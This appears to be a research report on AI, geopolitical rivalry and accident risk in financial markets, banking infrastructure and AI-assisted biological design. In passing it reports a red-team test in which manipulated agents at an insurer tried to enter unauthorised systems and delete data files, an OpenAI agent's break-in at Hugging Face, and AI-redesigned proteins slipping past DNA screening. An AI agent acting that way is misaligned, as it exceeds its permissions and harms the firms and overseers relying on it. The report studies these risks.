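The authorities reacted quickly and publicly. They barred Lingjun, a well-known quantitative fund manager, from trading for three days, according to Caixin's *China Quant Funds in Firing Line Over Stock Market Volatility* (2024). On 28 February the China Securities Regulatory Commission promised to gradually reduce the size and borrowing of the DMA business, according to Caixin's *Securities Watchdog Tells Quant Funds to Downsize Popular Strategy* (2024). News of the restrictions raised fears of more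 forced selling, and an index of small companies fell 6.8% that day (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The regulator was trying to make the market safer, but its timing probably added to the fall.

Again, there is no sign that competition with the United States played a part. The funds were competing for returns, and the government was trying to stop domestic share prices from falling. The case also offers little support for the neglect version of the claim. Regulators did allow a risky strategy to grow too large, but Man Group's comparison suggests that American funds had run into similar trouble 17 years earlier. Regulators in both countries tightened controls in response to the crashes, whereas a government afraid of losing a race might have been reluctant to restrict its own firms.

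### What newer AI could change

Qatar Tribune's *Chinese hedge funds struggle to calm investors amid losses* (2024) reports that Liangdao, a quantitative fund manager, thought AI-driven models had helped create the boom and bust in small companies over the previous year. This is one firm's opinion, and a fund that has lost money has reason to blame a technology the whole industry uses. But the mechanism is plausible, because models trained on similar data may recommend similar trades.

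Using similar trading models can greatly increase the danger of a crash, even if each model is no more likely to make a mistake. Suppose that each of ten funds has a one in ten chance of selling heavily on a given day. If their decisions are independent, all ten will sell heavily on the same day about once in ten billion days. If they all follow the same model, this will happen about once in ten days. The average amount of selling is the same in both cases, so a regulator who inspected the funds one at a time would see no difference.

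In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of a small number of models could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. That would be an accident by the definition used here if nobody at the firm had intended it. It would also be hard to prove, because the model might have placed only ordinary-looking orders.

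Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), are more concerned about speed. When a shock hits, each bank or fund has to decide whether to keep its money where it is or pull out. If the others are going to pull out, it's best to go first. AI systems could decide much faster than committees of people, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. They could also decide that the shock is not serious and keep buying, which would calm the market. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to smooth out small disturbances but make the worst crises more severe.

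If they are right, years of calm markets would be poor evidence that AI trading is safe. Firms might even respond to the calm by borrowing more, as the Chinese funds did when their strategy seemed to be working.

Learning programs can also do harm without causing a crash. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which programs with private information learned to trade by trial and error. The programs came to earn more than they would have under normal competition, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

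This happened in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned to trade cautiously as long as prices were consistent with the others doing the same, and to trade aggressively for a while if they weren't. That threat kept them all cautious. In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs had no such strategy. An aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the program stopped trying it before it could learn that such trades made money on average. Because the programs all learned with the same bias, they all became too cautious.

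The simulation shows that trading programs can learn to collude, but not that those at real firms do. Real firms replace failing programs and can choose different learning methods, either of which might break up the collusion. The shared bias is more relevant to crashes, since programs that make the same mistake in quiet times may also do so in a crisis.

AI may also make markets safer. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) said in its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that AI could improve risk management and make it easier to find buyers and sellers, but that it could also make markets faster and more volatile under stress. In the 2010 crash, many firms withdrew because they could not tell whether the prices were real. An AI system that could quickly compare data feeds and news reports might have determined that no disaster had occurred and continued buying.

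### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also protect markets, and they do not depend on good models. These rules make an exchange stop trading after a large price movement, or before an automatic chain of orders can cause one. The pause that ended the fall in the E-mini was of the second kind. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange's software paused trading when a cascade of sell orders would have pushed the price outside a set range. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

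CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues are less certain. They found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and accept that the pause may still have been necessary. The regulators' staff did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

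The second crisis that day shows that a pause can also do harm. When the exchange stopped the E-mini, all traders stopped together and returned to a common auction. In the share market, individual firms paused at different moments as a precaution while trading continued, which removed buyers when sellers needed them most. Regulators acted on this lesson within weeks. Under a trial scheme, American exchanges began to suspend trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. The older market-wide circuit breakers had not tripped on 6 May.

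Rules that pause trading work best when buyers exist and only need time to think. They would have helped the Chinese funds less, because a fund that has to repay its debts still has to sell when trading resumes. Limits on borrowing and on crowded positions address that problem better, if regulators impose them before the crash. A short pause also helps little if the AI systems at many firms reach the same conclusion during it.

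Rivalry between states could make future crashes harder to contain, because exchanges and regulators are mostly national. If similar models trade in several countries, stopping one market may move the selling to another unless the authorities share information and coordinate their pauses. Governments that regard each other's regulators as adversaries would find this harder to do. The crashes of 2010, 2012 and 2024 did not test such cooperation, because each was handled largely by one country's authorities.

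## Frontier AI and the shared systems of banks in 2026

Banks rent computing power from a few cloud companies, and they buy security software, payment services and increasingly AI models from a few suppliers. If one supplier fails, many banks can lose the same service at once, even if none of them made a mistake. A trading halt protects a market from bad prices, but it doesn't help a bank whose computers have stopped working. The danger of a shared failure is older than frontier AI, but regulators worried more about it in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding flaws in software.

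### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Its Falcon program looks for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

According to CrowdStrike's analysis, published a few weeks later, the update contained a detection rule that needed 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had never used the 21st piece, so the mismatch had done no harm. The new rule used it, so Falcon tried to read memory beyond the data it had. CrowdStrike's checking software missed the error because it was built on the assumption that all 21 pieces would be there.

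CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. The South African bank Capitec had trouble with card payments, cash machines and its app. India's central bank said that only ten banks and finance companies had disruptions, all minor, partly because few Indian banks used CrowdStrike.

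CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of Falcon itself, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once, because a rule against a new kind of attack is less useful if it arrives late. If it had first sent the rule to one computer in a hundred and stopped when those crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Haste therefore helped cause the worldwide failure, but CrowdStrike was hurrying to keep up with hackers, and there is no sign that competition between states played a part.

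The outage did not become a financial crisis, because the banks still had their money and records and most services soon returned. A longer outage could be more dangerous. Suppose bank A owes bank B $500 million by noon, and B needs the money to pay bank C. If A is offline, B may have to borrow at short notice even though its own computers work. Depositors may also be unable to tell an offline bank from an insolvent one.

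The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, warned about shared suppliers in its June 2026 draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It found heavy concentration among the providers of cloud computing, hardware and the large AI models on which other products depend, and some companies operate at several of these levels. The FSB advises banks to have another supplier ready or to be able to do the work by hand. This is sensible for a single bank, but the second supplier may use the same cloud provider, and it may lack the capacity to serve every bank if they all switch on the same day.

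### Mythos and the letter to the G20

In spring 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report by the American bank JPMorganChase for its clients, Mythos could find flaws that the best human experts and earlier AI systems had missed. The FSB says some advanced models find flaws by reading a program's source code, examining the finished program, probing websites and feeding software malformed data until it fails. They can then exploit the flaws without human help, which gives banks less time to repair them.

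The same skill helps defenders, who can search their own systems first. JPMorganChase has tested Mythos or similar models, according to a footnote in the bank's report. *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the FSB on Mythos. Authorities in Germany, Australia, Canada and Britain published guidance on AI and cyber risk in 2026. A British group of banks and public authorities added AI attacks to the scenarios that banks use for emergency exercises.

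On 31 August the FSB published a letter from Bailey to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. In its press release, the FSB (2026) called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". Bailey wrote that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*), and that dependence on a few suppliers could turn this into a market-wide loss of confidence.

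Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of new models. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), he also wanted banks to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines. That ability would help after an attack or an accident, even if the bank didn't know which had happened.

The FSB had already listed dependence on suppliers and cyber risk among the dangers of AI in 2024, but AI became a higher priority more recently. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that Bailey's previous two letters had concentrated on other matters, including the conflict in the Middle East and private credit. The August letter is good evidence of what regulators feared, but it was two pages long and warned about what could happen, so it is weak evidence of how likely a serious failure is.

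Bailey also warned about borrowed money in share markets, high prices for AI-related investments, and the stakes that AI companies and cloud providers hold in each other. These dangers could combine. If a large cloud provider had a long outage, banks could lose a service they need while the shares they held as security for loans fell in value. The fall would be worse if many investors had borrowed to buy those shares.

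AI could contribute to such a failure through misuse, if somebody used it to attack a bank or supplier. It could also contribute by accident, if an AI agent exceeded its task or a company installed software too hastily.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker who breaks into a supplier can reach all its customers through software they trust. In the NotPetya attack of 2017, the attackers hid malware in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. The infected update reached Ukrainian banks and the local offices of foreign companies, and the malware then spread through those companies' networks abroad.

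NotPetya required skilled attackers, but the FSB expects advanced AI to let less skilled ones carry out complex operations. In one of the new British scenarios, a criminal uses AI agents to create false staff accounts inside a bank and then steal data and money on a large scale. Such a crime could do systemic damage, but it matters for the claim about accidents mainly because fear of it makes defenders hurry.

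### AI agents inside financial firms

Financial firms already use AI agents for fraud detection, customer service and office work. In a survey reported in CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 52% of respondents from the financial sector said they were actively adopting agents. More than half of these (29% of all respondents) were still running pilots.

The FSB's draft gives an example of an agent with a narrow task. A large international bank, which the FSB does not name, built it in three months to look for new kinds of fraud and propose rules for blocking them. The bank's fraud team has to approve each rule before it takes effect. This step matters because one bad rule could block thousands of honest payments within minutes. The agent contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in half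 a year.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test at a large life insurer in which testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent also tried to delete data files. This is evidence that agents can exceed their limits, but the testers were deliberately misleading them, and a criminal who did the same to a working agent would be misusing it. The test therefore doesn't show how often agents go wrong when no one is trying to mislead them.

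Even a very reliable agent can fail often if its tasks are long. The FSB notes that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and can make an error in any of them. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the agent has a 26% chance of making at least one error in a 300-step task. Most errors would be harmless, but an agent connected to payment systems could do damage before anyone noticed.

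The FSB's draft guidance recommended human approval for agents' high-risk actions, such as payments above a certain value. The board strengthened this advice in its final guidance of 15 October, after comments on the draft and after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to CNA, the board now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person.

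The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel rules to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance warns instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the guidance also says an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

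The change is an improvement. A bank can usually rely on an employee to know not to delete customer files when tidying a database, even if no rule forbids it. The employee also has a reason to be careful, since he could lose his job. A bank cannot assume that an AI agent has the same judgment or any similar reason to be careful, and a test the agent passed in March may be a poor guide to what it will do in June with access to another database.

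Human approval also has limits. An employee who sees hundreds of correct requests a day may approve them without reading them, so the FSB's draft advised firms to look for staff who never refuse. The FSB also acknowledged that people cannot follow every decision in real time once a firm uses many agents. Its 12 recommended practices are all voluntary, so a bank in a hurry can ignore them unless its national regulator has binding rules.

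An agent's mistake would often stay inside one bank, but it could spread if many banks used agents built on the same model. The FSB warns that suppliers may change a model without properly telling their customers. If a change made agents misread a common instruction, it could affect many banks on the same day, much as CrowdStrike's faulty rule did.

### Updates in a hurry

Banks and suppliers should expect more flaws and faster patching, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026). A patch repairs a flaw in software but can break something else, so companies normally test it before installing it. If attackers can exploit a newly discovered flaw within hours, waiting a week to test the patch is also dangerous.

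The more patches a supplier issues, the more likely it is that at least one will cause an outage. Suppose a supplier issues 20 patches a year, and each has a 0.5% chance of stopping its customers' computers. The chance of at least one outage in a year is about 10%. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and the supplier issues 200 equally reliable patches, the chance rises to 63%. It would rise further if the supplier also tested each patch less.

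The FSB tells banks to install patches "promptly but securely". It suggests that while engineers test a patch, a bank can put a filter in front of the faulty program to block attempts to exploit the flaw. Sending patches out in stages would limit the number of computers that fail if a patch is bad. But the last customers to receive the patch would remain exposed to attack for longer, so suppliers can't make the stages very long.

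Banks and insurers are also changing their software faster for ordinary business reasons. One large insurer described in the FSB's draft used AI tools to write six million lines of code in 2025. The FSB warns that defective code from such tools can damage data or make systems unavailable. AI may also reduce this risk, since the models that find flaws for attackers can check new code before a firm installs it.

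Hasty updating is the best supported of the three paths, because the CrowdStrike outage showed that a rushed update can stop many firms at once. The claim that AI makes such updates more common is still a forecast.

### Where national competition could enter

Rivalry between states could make these failures more likely if governments hid software flaws from each other. In May 2017 the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency had exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the NotPetya malware used the flaw that June to spread to unpatched computers. The agency's secrecy left everyone less time to repair their systems, although the harm came from a deliberate attack.

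Since September 2021, China has required companies to tell the government within two days about security flaws in their products. The same rules forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. The maker can still repair the flaw, but a Chinese researcher could not legally warn a foreign bank in the meantime.

AI may make this withholding worse, though that is only an inference. A model that finds many flaws gives intelligence agencies more to hoard, and a government might also stop a rival's banks from using its best defensive models. Banks in different countries often run the same software and pay each other every day, so a country that left a rival's banks exposed could suffer from any resulting outage. But a rival's model may soon find the same flaws, which would make hoarding them less useful.

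National competition could also create pressure to adopt AI quickly. There is good evidence of commercial pressure. The FSB names competition as one reason firms adopt AI, and its final guidance lists "reduced competitiveness" among the risks of not adopting it. The Chinese and US governments also encourage faster adoption. China has a plan to spread AI through its economy, and JPMorganChase writes that the United States is reducing regulatory obstacles for AI companies. But these general policies don't show that any bank shortened a test because of a foreign rival.

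Third, rival countries may build models with the same abilities as Mythos. JPMorganChase says China will do so, and argues that this will put finance and other civilian systems on the front line of a contest between states. This is a forecast by a bank that advises clients on geopolitics, and its report gives no examples of attacks on banks by such models. The forecast is still plausible, because a second source of powerful models would give attackers more choice, and nobody could withdraw an open-weight version. But companies within one country also compete, so the ability would probably spread even without national rivalry.

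Together these links suggest that national rivalry could lead to accidents indirectly. Each country builds models that are better at finding flaws, banks everywhere have less time to patch, and eventually a supplier sends out a bad update. The FSB's advice supports the second step, and CrowdStrike's outage supports the third. The first step is the weakest, because nobody knows how much more slowly these models would have improved if only companies had been competing.

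### Cooperation through the Financial Stability Board

Financial regulators have kept working together despite the rivalry. China and the United States are both members of the FSB. In his first letter as chair, in July 2025, Bailey called for continued cooperation in the face of geopolitical tension (FSB, 2025). The board's members discussed the AI guidance in London on 1 June 2026 (FSB, 2026). A senior official from Singapore led the work, and the board moved from a public draft to final guidance in about four months. In his August letter, Bailey wrote that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

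This suggests that rivalry does not make every country neglect shared dangers. Finance ministries have a strong reason to cooperate, because a failure in one country's banks can quickly cost another country money. But governments can agree on voluntary guidance more easily than they can share a newly discovered flaw. The FSB recommends that firms exchange information about AI incidents and near misses, and a government can support that without giving up much. If its intelligence agency finds a flaw that would let it enter a rival's systems, warning everyone would mean giving up that way in, and the FSB has no power to make the government do so.

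## AI-designed viruses and other biological design

Nobody can recall an organism that has escaped from a laboratory and begun to spread, whereas a bank can undo a bad software update. AI models can now propose a complete virus genome. Whether they make an accidental escape more likely depends on how much work it still takes to turn that sequence into a working virus, and on how carefully people do that work.

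### From a sequence to an organism

A biological design tool is an AI model, trained on biological data, that predicts or proposes proteins, genes or genomes. A genome is an organism's complete set of genetic instructions, a long string of DNA letters. Evo 2, which Drexel discusses in his New Atlantis essay, and the earlier Evo 1 were developed by Stanford University and the Arc Institute. They learned the patterns in these strings much as a chatbot's model learns the patterns in text. Evo produces the DNA sequence itself instead of giving a biologist advice, as a chatbot can.

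According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a fairly small model can do biological design if it has detailed biological data, while general-purpose AI improves mainly with huge amounts of data and computing power. Many more laboratories could therefore build a design tool than a frontier model.

A proposed sequence is only text until a supplier or a laboratory machine makes the DNA. Researchers then have to assemble it correctly, put it into cells that can carry out its instructions and test the result. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* points out that each stage is a chance to reduce the risk. For example, a supplier can refuse an order, and a safety committee can refuse an experiment.

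### The AI-designed bacteriophages

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that they had used Evo to design bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect only bacteria. The journal Science published the study, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues), in August 2026. The researchers' template was ΦX174, a tiny phage with 11 genes and 5,386 letters of DNA. Its genome was the first DNA genome that scientists read in full, in 1977, and they built a copy of it from chemicals in 2003.

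Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) describes how the team trained the models further on thousands of relatives of ΦX174, generated thousands of candidates and used software to discard the poor ones. The team then built and tested 285 designs, and 16 produced working phages. These 16 differed from their nearest natural relatives in 67 to 392 places, and some classification rules would count the most unusual one as a new species. Another contained a protein from a distant relative, a combination engineers had tried and failed to make work.

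Some of the 16 viruses reproduced faster than ΦX174, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. But all of them were close relatives of natural viruses. Scientists have been able to make viruses from known genomes for years, so the advance was in the design.

As precautions, the team chose a virus that cannot infect people and grew it only in harmless strains of E. coli. It worked in dedicated safety cabinets and never took the equipment out of the containment area. It also kept only designs with a spike protein similar to the original's, because that protein determines which bacteria the phage can infect. The 16 phages grew in the intended strain and a related one, but in none of the six other strains the team tried.

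Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. The Arc Institute writes that Evo therefore "cannot generate human viral sequences", but Homeland Security News Wire reports a weaker test result, that the model performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. A model that performs poorly may still sometimes succeed, and others may be able to retrain it.

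### How an accident could happen

One result of the study shows how an organism can differ from its design. The team mixed the new phages and tested them on three strains of E. coli that had become resistant to ΦX174. The mixture overcame all three within one to five rounds of growth, while ΦX174 alone failed. The phages that succeeded had formed in the culture, when pieces of two or three of the 16 designs recombined. The result was welcome because the team was looking for new treatments, but neither a person nor an AI model had designed those viruses.

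A design could also have a dangerous property that nobody foresaw. The 269 failures show that the models' predictions about whether a genome would work were usually wrong, even after careful filtering. Nearly all such errors are harmless because they produce nothing that can grow. A virus that works but also does something nobody tested for would be more worrying. The 16 working phages are weak evidence against rare surprises of this kind. If one working design in ten could infect an unexpected strain, there would still be a 19% chance that none of the 16 could.

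An accident with phages would usually have small consequences. It could be more serious with the viruses that doctors use to carry genes into patients, if a design tool wrongly predicted which cells a new version would enter. Patients could be hurt, but an outbreak would be unlikely as long as the virus could not copy itself.

Laboratory infections can happen without AI, as the SARS cases in Beijing showed in 2004. AI would add to the danger mainly by giving researchers more designs to build and test. But it could reduce the danger if software discarded enough bad designs that researchers needed fewer experiments.

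Automation could lead to accidents by leaving less time for review. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and reduced the cost of ingredients for making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. That work was harmless, but checking 36,000 experiments for five minutes each would take a person 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. In practice, people would have to approve a range of experiments and trust the system to stay within it.

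Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have developed AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, supplied its chemicals and fixed some breakdowns, and that the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks has questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Turner also distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity, because a laboratory could run every machine correctly and still make something it shouldn't.

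Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has yet run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism or toxin. It warns that an agent with a broad goal, outside tools and weak supervision might take a dangerous step that nobody asked for. AI agents have already exceeded their limits in computer systems, including in the break-in at Hugging Face. An agent that did so in a biological laboratory would be working with physical materials, though the laboratory would also slow it down.

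### The toxic molecules of 2022

A frequently cited example of dangerous AI design was a deliberate experiment. The organisers of an arms-control conference invited researchers at a drug company to speak, and encouraged speakers to consider how someone could misuse their work. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* describes how the researchers adapted a drug-design model to look for poisons. The model proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers published the study in 2022.

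The search for toxic molecules took less than six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, but nobody made the molecules, so their toxicity remained a prediction. The study showed how easily people could use a helpful tool to cause harm deliberately. It gives little evidence about accidents, because the researchers were trying to find toxic molecules. It also concerned chemicals, which cannot multiply as viruses can.

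### Why good advice may not be enough

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 participants to test whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do practical laboratory work.

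For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety filters switched off.

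Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI) and generally got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis added later, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

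The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The tasks were also separate and partly simplified, so even the nine people who finished did not show that they could run a whole project alone.

AI has helped beginners much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores.

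One explanation for the contrast is that written advice cannot teach a beginner to handle cells. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models' advice was also often wrong, as Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues found when they analysed the participants' conversations with the models (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). They also report that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Current models might therefore help beginners more than the models in the trial did, but no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the size of the change is unknown.

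Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection in any case, because the simplest ways to cause harm need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, their own and their colleagues'. That experience deserves some weight, although people with so much practice may underestimate how hard the basics are for a beginner.

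This evidence about novices is more relevant to misuse than to accidents. The people most likely to cause a serious laboratory accident are trained scientists, who already have the skills, the equipment and sometimes the dangerous organisms. AI can help them too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient in tests with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. Hong and colleagues did not test experts, but the phage study shows that an expert team can already turn an AI design into a working virus.

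### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that sell DNA can stop a dangerous design before anyone makes it, by screening orders. The American government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says the order left the future of screening uncertain. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

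The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, explains the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check who their customers are and screen every order of at least 50 letters. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

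Screening of DNA orders is mostly aimed at people who want to cause harm, but it could prevent some accidents. If an AI tool proposed something close to a known toxin and the researcher didn't notice, the supplier's software might flag it. Screening would be less useful against a new design with an unforeseen danger, because it relies on what scientists already know to be dangerous. It would also do little to stop an approved laboratory from ordering a dangerous sequence for good reasons and then handling it badly.

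Screening also needs regular updates. In October 2025, researchers reported that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. The companies supplied fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times, and the researchers had not shown that the proteins would be harmful.

The policy has large gaps. It exempts private laboratories without federal money, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to write the standards and test the screeners, has no guaranteed budget for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also objects that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, although laboratories already own many older ones (Wang, 2026, *New US Rules for Regulating Synthetic DNA*, China Science Daily).

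### American and Chinese rules

The United States has binding laboratory safety rules for a list of especially dangerous pathogens, but many of its other requirements are conditions of federal funding. China's general Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, grades laboratories by the danger of the organisms they handle and sorts biotechnology research by risk. So the Chinese rules are not obviously weaker on paper.

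How well people follow the rules is harder to compare. The US Defense Department made the same kind of mistake as the Beijing laboratory of 2004 when, for years, it shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories that should have received dead ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the shipments went to several states and other countries. The two cases show that neither country has reliably enforced a basic check, but they are too few to tell which has more accidents.

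The United States tightened its policy on high-risk research in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said some categories of research are too risky to pursue, including dangerous "gain-of-function" work, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and foreign research without proper oversight. The policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)).

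*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American effort to screen DNA orders with those in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The American policy affects Chinese suppliers only if they want to sell to researchers with American federal funding. It is much less clear how carefully Chinese suppliers screen their other orders, so there is no sound basis for ranking the United States and China on screening.

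The release of biological models depends heavily on developers' choices. Evo's developers voluntarily left the dangerous viruses out of its training data. This precaution also makes the model less useful for designing vaccines, because it performs poorly on the proteins of human viruses, which fits the race models' assumption that safety reduces performance. A developer that feared losing to a foreign competitor would have a reason to put the data back, but there is no documented case of one doing so for that reason.

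### Whether the biotechnology race weakens these rules

The US and China both treat biotechnology as a strategic contest. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed to ban many American investments in Chinese biotechnology, including laboratory automation, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026). A week earlier, China had restricted transfers of ownership in some biotechnologies, including gene therapy, according to BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals*.

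A government that fears falling behind another country could approve products faster or delay new safety rules. In 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, warned that China was pulling ahead and gave this as a reason to lighten regulation, recommending simpler routes to market for familiar products. But a simpler approval process for a familiar crop or enzyme does not mean less care with dangerous viruses.

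John Crowley, who heads the American biotechnology industry's main association, responded to the Treasury proposal by saying that "we cannot restrict our way to success". He was talking about limits on investment, but this kind of language about competition is easy to misread as being about laboratory safety.

There is no sign that the United States delayed its gene synthesis screening rules to keep up with China, although it spent 18 months replacing its framework during a race between the two countries. The delayed rule was meant to be stricter, since the 2025 order called for stronger enforcement, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

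Commercial competition has a clearer effect. The preamble to the new policy acknowledges that responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. A rule for the whole American market would remove the cost advantage of skipping them there, which helps explain why large American suppliers support one. Foreign firms could still undercut American suppliers wherever the rule did not apply.

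### Whether the race pays for better biosecurity

Rivalry can also persuade politicians to support precautions. Hopkins attributes the political momentum behind screening partly to national security concerns that both American parties share, though she also notes industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening. They argued that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them.

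In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely the analysts think an attack is.

Supporters also hope that American rules will spread abroad. According to the AEI article, Chinese suppliers would have to meet American screening standards or lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. This could work without a treaty or trust between the governments.

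But it works only while Chinese companies have American customers to lose, and the rivalry is pushing the two industries apart. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) describes growing American restrictions on Chinese biotechnology, including a list of "companies of concern" that the government is due to publish by 18 December. American drug companies depend too much on Chinese research and manufacturing services to leave quickly, so the United States still has influence over how Chinese suppliers screen their orders. It would lose much of that influence if it succeeded in separating the industries.

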